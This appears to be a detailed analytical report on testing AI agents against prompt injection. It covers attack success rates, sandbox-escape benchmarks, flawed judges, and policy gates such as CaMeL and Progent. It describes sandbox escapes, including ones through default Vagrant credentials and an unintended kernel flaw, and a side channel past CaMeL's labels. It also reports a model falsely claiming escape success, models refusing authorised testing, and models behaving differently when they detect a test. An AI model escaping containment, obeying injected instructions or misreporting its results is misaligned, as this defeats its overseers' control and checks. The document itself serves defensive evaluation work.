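If testers start outside and can only send emails, the exercise covers the whole chain from the inbox to the gate, but it may barely test the later parts. For example, if the model follows one planted instruction in a thousand, a thousand malicious emails will produce, on average, one malicious tool call for the gate to check.

If the testers control the model from the start and find no successful attack, the result supports a claim about the gate and the container whichever model the company uses, including later ones. A successful attack shows a real flaw, although an outsider would still have to fool the model to reach it.

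Anthropic's sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 also started with the model inside, and Help Net Security reports that most of the more than 1,800 scenarios could be solved only by escaping. But nobody had told the model to attack, so the low escape rate partly reflects its tendency not to try. Testing whether a container holds requires an attacker that is trying to escape.

An exercise that starts inside leaves out the employees who approve messages and any monitoring that might detect a flood of strange emails. A company that can afford both kinds of exercise should run both and report them separately.

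### How long they work

A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In a benchmark by Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, this benchmark tests tool use with a fixed pool of attacks from a public contest, chosen because they worked on several models. The card also describes a separate test of Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 10.0% of the time when the model reasoned at length and 17.5% when it did not.

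If every attempt independently had the same 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Gray Swan measured only 63.0% for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If 63% of scenarios are vulnerable, with a 7.5% chance of success at each attempt, and the other 37% resist every attack in the pool, the expected rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts are 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones. Other mixtures would also fit, and attempts that share a trick tend to fail together.

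It would be a mistake to conclude that the resistant scenarios are safe. Anthropic reports what happened when Gray Swan improved Shade, its automated attacker, by training it for longer on more varied attacks. Both versions had 200 attempts at each of the same 40 coding scenarios. These are the results for models that reason before acting, without extra safeguards:

| Model | Older attacker: successful attempts | Older attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: successful attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
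|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 | 56.87% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 | 86.87% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 | 90.93% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 | 19.47% | 36 |

With Opus 5 as the target, thirteen scenarios withstood 200 attempts by the older attacker, but the stronger attacker broke all of them. A success rate that levels off may only show that the attacker has run out of new methods. Opus 5 also looked more resistant than Fable 5 against the older attacker, but slightly less resistant against the stronger one. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and real attackers rarely get to practice this way.

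An extra safeguard that looks for planted instructions in tool results cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%. The attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For an owner worried about a single theft, the number of scenarios with a successful attack matters more than the share of attempts that succeed.

The figures in the Fable 5.1 row describe the product as users get it, with Anthropic's cybersecurity filter diverting some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, the filter diverted about 64% of requests, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that used Fable 5.1 without the diversion would be running a different system, which these figures don't describe.

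On Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which replays 1,804 attacks from public contests, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The rates for Opus 5 were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. These results are a large improvement on Opus 4.5, but they come from a different benchmark and stop at fifteen attempts, so they can't be compared directly with the 63.0%.

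These rates also depend on which attacks are in the pool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a 2.0% rate for Opus 5 at fifteen attempts. Anthropic's later figure of 4.8% is for a larger set, with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Models that contestants attacked directly usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because the attacks were tailored to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody had tailored these attacks to Fable 5.1.

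Results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processed. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

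Attempts are only one measure of effort. A tester who spends a week reading the gate's code has made no attempts, yet may be closer to an exploit than a program that has sent 10,000 emails. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. So their success rates can't be used to judge whether 40 working days is realistic for the office assistant. To support a claim about effort, testers need to record their hours, skills, tools and computing costs as well as the number of attempts.

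### Contests and bounties

Instead of hiring attackers, a company could offer a prize to whoever breaks the assistant. Schneier (1998), in *Crypto-Gram*, called it a fallacy to conclude that a product is secure because nobody has claimed the prize. He wrote that such contests are generally unfair, that nobody controls the analysis and that the prizes rarely attract serious work. A post on the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), quotes his arithmetic. At $125 an hour for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work, which is not enough time even to read the code. A $100,000 prize is still too small for a thorough job. A million dollars starts to be interesting, but most companies can't afford it.

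The office assistant's 40 working days come to 320 hours, or $40,000 at Schneier's 1998 rate. An expert who expected a one-in-ten chance of winning would need a prize of $400,000 to break even on average. Another person who replied to Schneier on the same list added that a successful entrant may keep quiet, wait for the product to ship and then profit from the flaw. Bug bounties have the same weakness when a flaw is worth more to a criminal than to the owner.

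But large contests do find flaws. In the contest Nasr and colleagues ran, participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Gray Swan was able to create its benchmarks because contestants supplied so many working attacks. I think both sides are right, but about different targets.

An entrant can write a prompt in a few minutes and see at once whether it worked, so even a modest contest can attract thousands of attempts on a model. The gate, the container and the proxy are more like the products Schneier had in mind, because entrants have to study them before they can attack them. The company would do better to pay skilled testers by the day for those parts, perhaps with a bonus for a working exploit. If it runs a contest anyway and nobody wins, the result is evidence of security only to the extent that the organisers know who entered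 and how long they worked.

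## Checking that the exercise could have found a flaw

Skilled attackers can work for weeks and find nothing because of a fault in the exercise. For example, the malicious emails may have gone to a spam folder, or the script that looks for stolen files may have stopped running. The company would then see the same result as if the assistant had resisted every attack. Before relying on a clean result, the company needs to confirm that the same attackers, tools and scoring can detect a flaw it knows is there.

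A positive control is a system with a known flaw, used to check that the exercise could have found one. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. In Kaur's view, nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a clean result is without that rate.

### Three checks

The company can plant known flaws in a copy of the system and count how many the attackers find. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a similar check in a project where AI agents wrote software to verify other programs' answers, and automatic tests decided whether to accept the agents' work. The researchers planted 61 defects of six types, and the tests let 14 through. The tests stopped all 39 defects of one type but none of the seven of another, so the overall rate of 77% doesn't reveal that they missed one type entirely. After repairs,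 the tests stopped all 14, but the rerun doesn't show how they would handle new defects.

Attacking the system with its defences off shows whether the attacks work at all. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, did this with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their defence, SA-CUA, hides anything outsiders could have written from the model that plans the actions. No attack succeeded against it in any of three sets of tasks, but the results without it show that these zeros are not equally informative:

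| Set of tasks | Tasks | Broken without the defence (Qwen3.8-27B, three tries) | Broken without the defence (GPT-5.6-Luna, one try) | Broken with SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack unrelated to the user's task (WASP) | 42 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Attack mixed into content the task needs | 65 | 30 | 25 | 0 |
| Attack swaps a value the task needs | 78 | 34 | 30 | 0 |

In the WASP tasks, the defence had only two or three working attacks to stop, so a useless defence would have scored almost as well.

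*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the original WASP attacks no longer worked on recent models. The agent's task was to post a fixed comment on a software issue, which it could do without reading the description that contained the attack. The researchers made the comment depend on the description, replaced a conspicuous title ("A note from a gentleman thief") and had an AI attacker revise failed attacks up to five times. Attacks then succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a defensive prompt and never with the researchers' own defence, which masks the untrusted parts of a page.

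They also broke their defence on purpose by marking the description as trusted, and only 6% of attacks succeeded. If each of the benchmark's 12 attacks independently had a 6% chance of success, a single run would miss the flaw almost half the time, even though the flaw was directly exposed to the attacks.

The company can send the same emails to a test copy of the office assistant whose gate allows everything and whose container has an open network. If no files leave that copy either, a clean result with the gate on is no evidence about the gate. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent had this kind of zero baseline.

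The company can also confirm from its logs that each attack reached its target. An email that the model ignores, for example, doesn't test the gate. Attacks often stop partway. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) reports that the WASP researchers found agents begin to follow planted instructions far more often than they complete the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts an attack as successful once it diverts the agent from the user's task. This measure shows how many attacks got past the model, though it would be the wrong one for a claim about stolen data.

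### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, planted flaws in containers and measured how often AI models escaped. In their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, the model works at a command line in a container inside a virtual machine, so a model that gets out is still confined. To succeed, it must read a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. The researchers tell the model that its job is to escape, but not which flaw to use. They also wrote a script that exploits the flaw in each task, which proves that every container has a way out.

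The 18 tasks cover three layers: four concern orchestration software, which manages groups of containers; eight concern the runtime, which starts each container and applies its settings; and six concern the kernel, the shared core of the operating system. A security professional would need less than ten minutes for a level 1 task, such as one in which the container can send commands to the container software, and up to two hours for a level 5 task. Each model attempted each task five times.

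The table gives the share of trials in which the model escaped, for eight of the models. The token limit is the most text a model could process in one trial.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
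| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% |

The researchers reported no success at levels 4 and 5 for the original models, which had the smaller limit. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, which built the benchmark with the University of Oxford, reports the same. But the 14% for Opus 4.5 comes from the paper's full results, which list two escapes in five trials of one level 5 task. Opus 4.5 is known to have found an unintended way out of that task, which may explain the discrepancy.

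If a company had used GPT-5 to test the two level 4 containers, none of the ten trials would have revealed a flaw, although both containers had a working exploit. Marchand and colleagues warn that when a model fails every trial at a given token limit, this does not rule out a flaw.

In another version of the test, the models knew what the flaw was. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved little. Similarly, a company whose testers miss a planted flaw can tell them where it is. If they can then exploit it, the problem was their search, and if they still can't, they lack the skill to exploit it.

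Results on these tasks don't transfer easily to other products. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* reports zero escapes when the company ran all the scenarios against its own isolation product. The planted flaws belong to Docker, Kubernetes and old Linux kernels, so the result shows that these flaws don't carry over to Edera's product. To show that the exercise could have found a flaw in that product, Edera would have to plant one there.

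### Newer models and a larger budget

Within about two months of publication, the public tasks no longer usefully measured the strongest model. Claude Mythos Preview escaped at least once in each of the 18 tasks, and in 84% of trials overall. However, the researchers had also raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 100 million and had not rerun the older models, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the newer model from that of the higher limit.

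The budget probably accounts for some of the improvement. In the original runs, each tenfold increase in tokens used raised the success rate by about the same amount. Opus 4.5 kept working until its tokens ran out in nearly every failed trial, so it might have escaped more often with 40 times as many. GPT-5.2 would probably have gained less, because it stopped early in 92% of its failures.

But the budget alone can't explain the results, because all four newer models in the table had 100 million tokens and only Mythos Preview solved either of the level 4 tasks. Counting only the escapes that the newer models made within their first 2.5 million tokens would isolate the effect of the models, and the researchers' plots of success against tokens used make this possible. A detection probability measured with one attacker and one budget is therefore weak evidence about another attacker, or about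 the same attacker with a larger budget.

### When the test environment misleads

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues discovered four ways out that they had not intended:

- A model guessed the virtual machine's default username and password, both "vagrant", and logged in from the container.
- Another model remembered that Vagrant, the software that creates the virtual machines, has a publicly known default key. It downloaded the key and logged in.
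- In a task about a difficult flaw in the kernel's networking code, a model used an easier flaw in the same old kernel.
- In a task built around a flaw in a kernel feature called eBPF, Opus 4.5 used Dirty COW, a different flaw that the kernel also had.

The scoring program checked only whether the model had submitted the text of the hidden file, so it would have counted all four as successes. The researchers caught them by reading the records of successful escapes, and then closed each route. The password and the key were faults in the test's virtual machine, so using them did not show whether a model could exploit the planted flaw. A company that found the same default password on its real host would still have a serious problem to fix.

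Environments can also hide flaws. In all 14 of its failed trials, Mythos Preview crashed its sandbox while attempting an exploit. The researchers scored crashes as failures because, in real use, a crash would attract attention and stop the attack. A company testing its own container should investigate crashes instead, because some of the newer models' crashes took down the whole virtual machine, which code in a container should not be able to do.

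Even the test with defences off can mislead. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, examined Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools. The benchmark added those tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them. When the researchers stopped this, the success rate against an undefended agent fell from about 70% to 9.25%. A defence that only stopped the benchmark from adding those tools would therefore have looked like a large improvement.

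They found a different kind of error in AgentDojo. Some of its attacks overwrote information that the agent needed, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent failed its task even if it resisted the attack. One scoring rule also rejected a correctly delivered message if the agent had sent the same person a second one. Fixing these errors raised the share of tasks that an undefended agent completed under attack from 61% to 72%.

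### Failures that look like safety

An AI attacker may give up or refuse to attack. In Marchand and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the outset, although its instructions described the work as authorised security research. Refusals later in the work were more common, and about 46% of its trials contained refusal language. In one task it answered that escape from the sandbox was impossible, but three newer models later escaped from the same container in all five of their trials.

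Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to security. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a test in which no attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded under the default instructions. The records showed that the agent often treated the request as too vague and put off payment, so the researchers told the agent it had enough information to act. A defence can also stop attacks by disabling the agent. In one of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, a program that screens text for injections cut attack success from 56% to zero, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 52% to 7%. CaMeL also lost utility on a benchmark called AgentDyn. Testers should therefore report utility next to every attack success rate.

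Automatic judges make mistakes in both directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human ratings of 6,642 outputs from jailbreak attacks and found that the judges did little better than chance. Another automatic judge had marked all of these outputs as harmful, but people rated 5,205 of them harmless. Because the study left out the outputs that this judge had marked as safe, it mostly reveals false alarms. It can't show how often a judge misses a successful attack, the error that would produce a false clean result.

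*SynChain* (2026) checked whether its judge had missed successful attacks. Reviewers who had not seen the judge's verdicts examined 100 records chosen without regard to the outcome. They agreed with the judge on 96, and the other four were false alarms by the judge, so they found no missed attacks. The published agreement statistics imply that the sample contained either 32 or 64 successful attacks. If it contained 32, a judge that misses 9% of successful attacks would still have had about a 5% chance of catching them all.

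Judges that rely on an agent's own account may also accept false claims. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts to escape the sandbox. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges struggle to tell such claims from true ones. On one benchmark, none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. An attacking agent might likewise falsely report that it had tested the package proxy.

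It is safer to check what happened in the system, as Seip and colleagues did. The company could put a unique string in each test mailbox and watch for it on every route out. It should then leak some of these strings itself, including encoded copies, to confirm that the judge detects them.

A model that detects a test may also behave differently. Seip and colleagues removed clues such as web addresses that pointed to the test machine. Kaur warns that if the target is more careful when it detects signs of a test, a positive control will overstate how well the exercise can find the target's flaws. Testers who send requests straight to the policy gate avoid this problem because the gate's rules are fixed.

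### Ten flaws in the office assistant

Suppose the company plants ten flaws in a copy of the office assistant and asks the team to keep searching after it finds the first one. The team finds six in 40 working days, so the estimated detection probability is 60%.

Ten flaws are too few for a precise estimate. The exact 95% interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, runs from about 26% to 88%. Its lower end is the probability *p* at which the team would find six or more flaws only 2.5% of the time:

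P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summing over k from 6 to 10

The upper end is the probability at which the team would find six or fewer flaws only 2.5% of the time. If the team had found 60 of 100 flaws, the interval would be about 50% to 70%.

This calculation assumes that the team had the same independent chance of finding each flaw. The results might instead look like this:

| Where the flaws were | Planted | Found |
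|---|---|---|
| Gate's rules | 4 | 4 |
| Container's settings | 2 | 2 |
| Package proxy | 2 | 0 |
| Isolation software | 1 | 0 |
| Side channel | 1 | 0 |

The 60% is an average over the flaws that the company chose to plant. If it had planted only gate flaws, the estimate would have been 100%, and the company would not have learned that its team may be unable to find flaws in the proxy. The company could hire someone who knows network services and repeat the check.

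Planting all the flaws in one copy also makes the team divide its time between them. Giving each flaw its own copy and campaign would match the definition of detection probability more closely, but ten campaigns of 40 days would take 400 days of expert work. All ten results also come from one team, so the interval doesn't cover differences between teams.

Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. People who plant a flaw must first think of it, so they tend to choose familiar types. Every task in SandboxEscapeBench uses a publicly documented kind of flaw, and a model may reproduce the exploit from its training data, as one did with the Vagrant key. People who plant a flaw also know that it works and that an attacker can reach it. Testers who expect planted flaws may search longer than they would in a system that might have none. The company's engineers have also already reviewed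 the assistant and fixed what they noticed, so any remaining flaws are ones that careful people missed.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a similar caveat about a related measure, the share of sabotage attempts an organisation catches when it has instructed an AI system to make them. Better detection in such an experiment probably means better detection in practice, but the two rates are not the same.

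The company can reduce the difference by reintroducing its own past flaws, especially those that earlier reviews missed. Somebody outside the team should plant them and keep the number secret. AISI keeps some of its escape tasks private, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers. Even with these precautions, the company should treat 60% as optimistic when deciding how much a clean result should raise its confidence that the assistant is secure.

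## What tests of agents with policy gates have found

Researchers have been testing designs like the office assistant's gate since 2025. The results show how much a gate can reduce successful attacks, how much ordinary work it can block, and what a benchmark can miss. Most of the tests involve CaMeL, which controls where untrusted data can go, or Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of rules.

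### How CaMeL works

CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time. A task goes through five steps:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside content. It writes a short Python program for the whole task.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns an email, the interpreter stores it in a variable, and the planning model never sees the contents.
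3. If the program needs something from the email, such as a date, it passes the variable to a second model. This quarantined model can read the email but has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a set of security policies.

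In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asks the agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to an employee. The planning model writes the program before anything opens the notes, so an instruction hidden in them cannot add an email to a stranger. At most, untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

A hidden instruction can still corrupt the values that the program uses. If the program asks the quarantined model to find the employee's address in the notes, the instruction could make the model return the attacker's address instead. The policies in step 5 are meant to stop this, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

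### How Progent works

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate between an unmodified agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the gate refuses any call that matches no rule. In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice titled "TODOs for the week". A language model writes the first set of rules from this request, allowing only a search for that email.

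The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to Slack, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to messages addressed to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the agent obeys and tries to send the email, the gate blocks the call because no rule allows the tool for sending email.

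The model that writes the rules could itself follow the hidden instruction and propose a rule that allows sending email. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If the new rules allow only calls that the old ones allowed, the change takes effect automatically. If they allow more, the change needs approval. The system's owner can have Progent refuse all such changes, refer them to a person, or accept them all, which removes the solver's protection. In the researchers' tests on AgentDojo, 6% of changes needed approval.

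FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), combines parts of both approaches. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and as secret or public. Like CaMeL, it can hide untrusted tool results in variables, but its planner works step by step, while CaMeL's writes one program at the start. If the planner does read a stranger's email, FIDES marks the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses consequential actions, such as sending email to an outside address.

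### What the designs leave out

CaMeL is designed to prevent untrusted text from adding a step to the plan and to ensure that every tool call satisfies the policies. Progent is designed to ensure that every call satisfies the current rules and that the rules never loosen without approval. None of these designs guarantees that a model will resist deception.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) says that Progent does not protect against misleading text, which CaMeL's designers also leave out of scope. Narisetty et al. point out that Progent also does not check where a tool-call argument came from. If a rule allows any message to a certain colleague, an attacker can choose what the message contains.

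CaMeL falls back on user approval when a sensitive action has to depend on untrusted data, and Progent does so when its rules need to expand, so neither protects a user who approves the wrong request.

CaMeL's designers demonstrated that their own system is vulnerable to side channels. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, explain one way that the labels marking data as secret can fail. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. The program can then send an email if "rich" is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. An outsider can't write the program, so this is more a gap in the security guarantee than a ready-made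 attack.

In their other example, when a program fails, CaMeL tries again using ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether the policies blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough attempts could learn the secret one bit at a time. FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets when they affect only which step the agent takes next.

### The first results

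The designers' own tests used static attacks. These are the figures that made the designs well known:

| Design | Model | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | o3 | AgentDojo | None that its threat model covers | 77%, against 84% with no defence |
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 1.0%, against 39.9% with no defence | Little changed |
| Progent | GPT-4o | Agent Security Bench | 3.9%, against 70.3% with no defence | Little changed |
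| FIDES | GPT-4o and o1 | AgentDojo | None that its policies cover | 8% (GPT-4o) and 16% (o1) more than a basic planner under policy checks |

Reports of zero successful attacks depend on what counts as an attack. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections succeeded against CaMeL. In one, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had changed the file. The designers had excluded such cases from their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring program wrongly counted the quotation as following the injected instruction. FIDES's designers also excluded two injections as outside the scope of their policies. These exclusions are reasonable, but the claim "stops all attacks" leaves them out.

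Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the attack success rate without defenses on Agent Security Bench fell from about 70% to 9.25% once the benchmark stopped adding the attacker's tools to those the agent had chosen. If Progent's test on this benchmark had the same fault, much of the improvement came from blocking tools that the agent had not chosen.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

AgentDojo, where CaMeL lost only seven percentage points, suits systems that plan everything at the start. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. An agent asked to "Pay the bill", for instance, can plan in advance to read a file and then send money. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence can ignore every outside instruction with little loss in performance.

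AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and 560 combinations of a task with an attack. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent must follow, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. The attacks are static. The table gives the results as percentages:

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
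|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 51.7 | 57.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 25.0 | 16.1 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | None | 60.0 | 55.4 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Progent | 13.3 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 10.0 | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Progent | 3.3 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| All four models | CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

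CaMeL scored zero in the last column, but the other two columns show that it never completed a task, with or without an attacker. A program that answered every request with an error message would get the same three scores, so the zero doesn't show whether CaMeL could resist these attacks while doing useful work.

Detectors, like fixed rules, can produce such a score. ProtectAI, which screens text for injections, let through fewer than 1% of the attacks, and the agent using it completed fewer than 2% of the tasks when there was no attack.

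With Progent, the agent completed some tasks, but Progent's rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew. The errors accumulated over long tasks until the gate blocked almost every useful tool. GPT-4o with Progent completed no more than 5.8% of tasks, so it both completed the user's task and resisted the attack in at most 5.8% of cases. GPT-4o alone completed 55.5% of tasks and resisted 62.2% of attacks, so it must have done both in at least 17.7% of cases. The undefended agent therefore did better on this combined measure. Owners still need to see both the completion and resistance rates, because an owner who fears a theft far more than an unfinished task would weigh them differently.

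Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, repeated the test with two other models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-35B. CaMeL again completed none of the 60 tasks and stopped all 560 attacks. It did complete 13 of 28 separate "validator" cases, so the software was not simply broken. Progent cut successful attacks from 282 to 66 with GPT-4o-mini, but with Qwen3.5-35B successful attacks rose from 180 to 510. A gate that only blocks calls should not make more attacks succeed, so a fault in the set-up or the scoring seems more likely than a real increase in risk.

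*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how an easy benchmark can hide differences between defences. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded, even with no defence, because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. Whether CaMeL's extra security justifies completing fewer tasks depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. PromptArmor's 7.5% also comes from attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

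### What the policy checks add

CaMeL has two layers of protection, the plan made in advance and the policies that check each call. Garby and colleagues measured what the second layer adds by running CaMeL with its policies off and then on. They used AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 16 user tasks, nine static attacks on each and three repetitions. Some of the attacked runs did not finish, so the totals differ:

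| Model | Policies | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 104 of 144 | 378 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 148 of 357 | 357 of 357 |

Five of 622 attacks on CaMeL succeeded with its policies off and none of 588 succeeded with them on, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks with them on. Most of the protection on this benchmark therefore came from planning in advance. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call that no sensible program for the user's task would include. For example, an instruction to send money has no effect on a program that only lists recent transactions.

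Even that protection did not cover one task, which told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, using whichever tool the instruction required. With the policies off, anyone who controlled the file could therefore direct the agent's actions.

The five attacks don't measure the full value of the policies, because nobody designed the attacks to get past the plan. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other 47 pairings, where the program already contains the call the attack needs and the policies are the main protection.

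TypeGuard, which Garby and colleagues cite, enforces policies similar to CaMeL's and also loses utility. On AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, it completed 15 with its policies off and 8 with them on, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. Many of the tasks require the agent to act on untrusted data, which strict policies forbid.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the planning model mark in advance which untrusted data the program may use for a sensitive action. With its checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 tasks using GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, and the attacker replaced the file. A payment rule can't separate genuine bills from forged ones, so blocking these attacks would also block the user's task.

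### Gates on a command line

Policy gates work best when each tool does one thing. Many agents instead have a command line, a single tool that can edit a file, install a program or contact a website. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such agents and adapted Progent and CaMeL to it. Their version of Progent breaks each command into parts and checks them against a list derived from the user's task. Their version of CaMeL keeps the idea of a data policy that outside text cannot change, but drops the interpreter and the quarantined model.

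Neither of the two gates, a version of CaMeL and a version of Progent, measurably reduced successful attacks on any of the five models. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no gate and 43.0% with either gate. The share of tasks completed fell from 54.0% with no gate to 31.5% with the CaMeL version and 17.0% with the Progent version. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time with no gate and 27.1% with the Progent version.

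The scoring method makes these results weaker evidence against gates than they appear. A language model judged each run and counted the agent as compromised if the injection had influenced its actions or decisions. Under the matching instructions for human reviewers, unsuccessful attempts also counted. An agent could therefore count as compromised even if the gate blocked its malicious command. Defences that change the model's behaviour have an advantage under this rule. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, had attack success rates 55% and 74% lower than the two models it was based on.

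The choice of attacks also matters, because the tests of the gates used a subset without data theft, the kind of attack a policy on data flows is best placed to stop. But several of the attacks asked for ordinary edits, such as lowering a version number in a project file or adding a line to a build script, and these do show a real limit. A coding agent has to edit files, and a rule that allows edits can't distinguish the ones the user wants from the ones an attacker wants. Nguyen and colleagues confine their conclusion to their own adaptations, which is fair to both designs.

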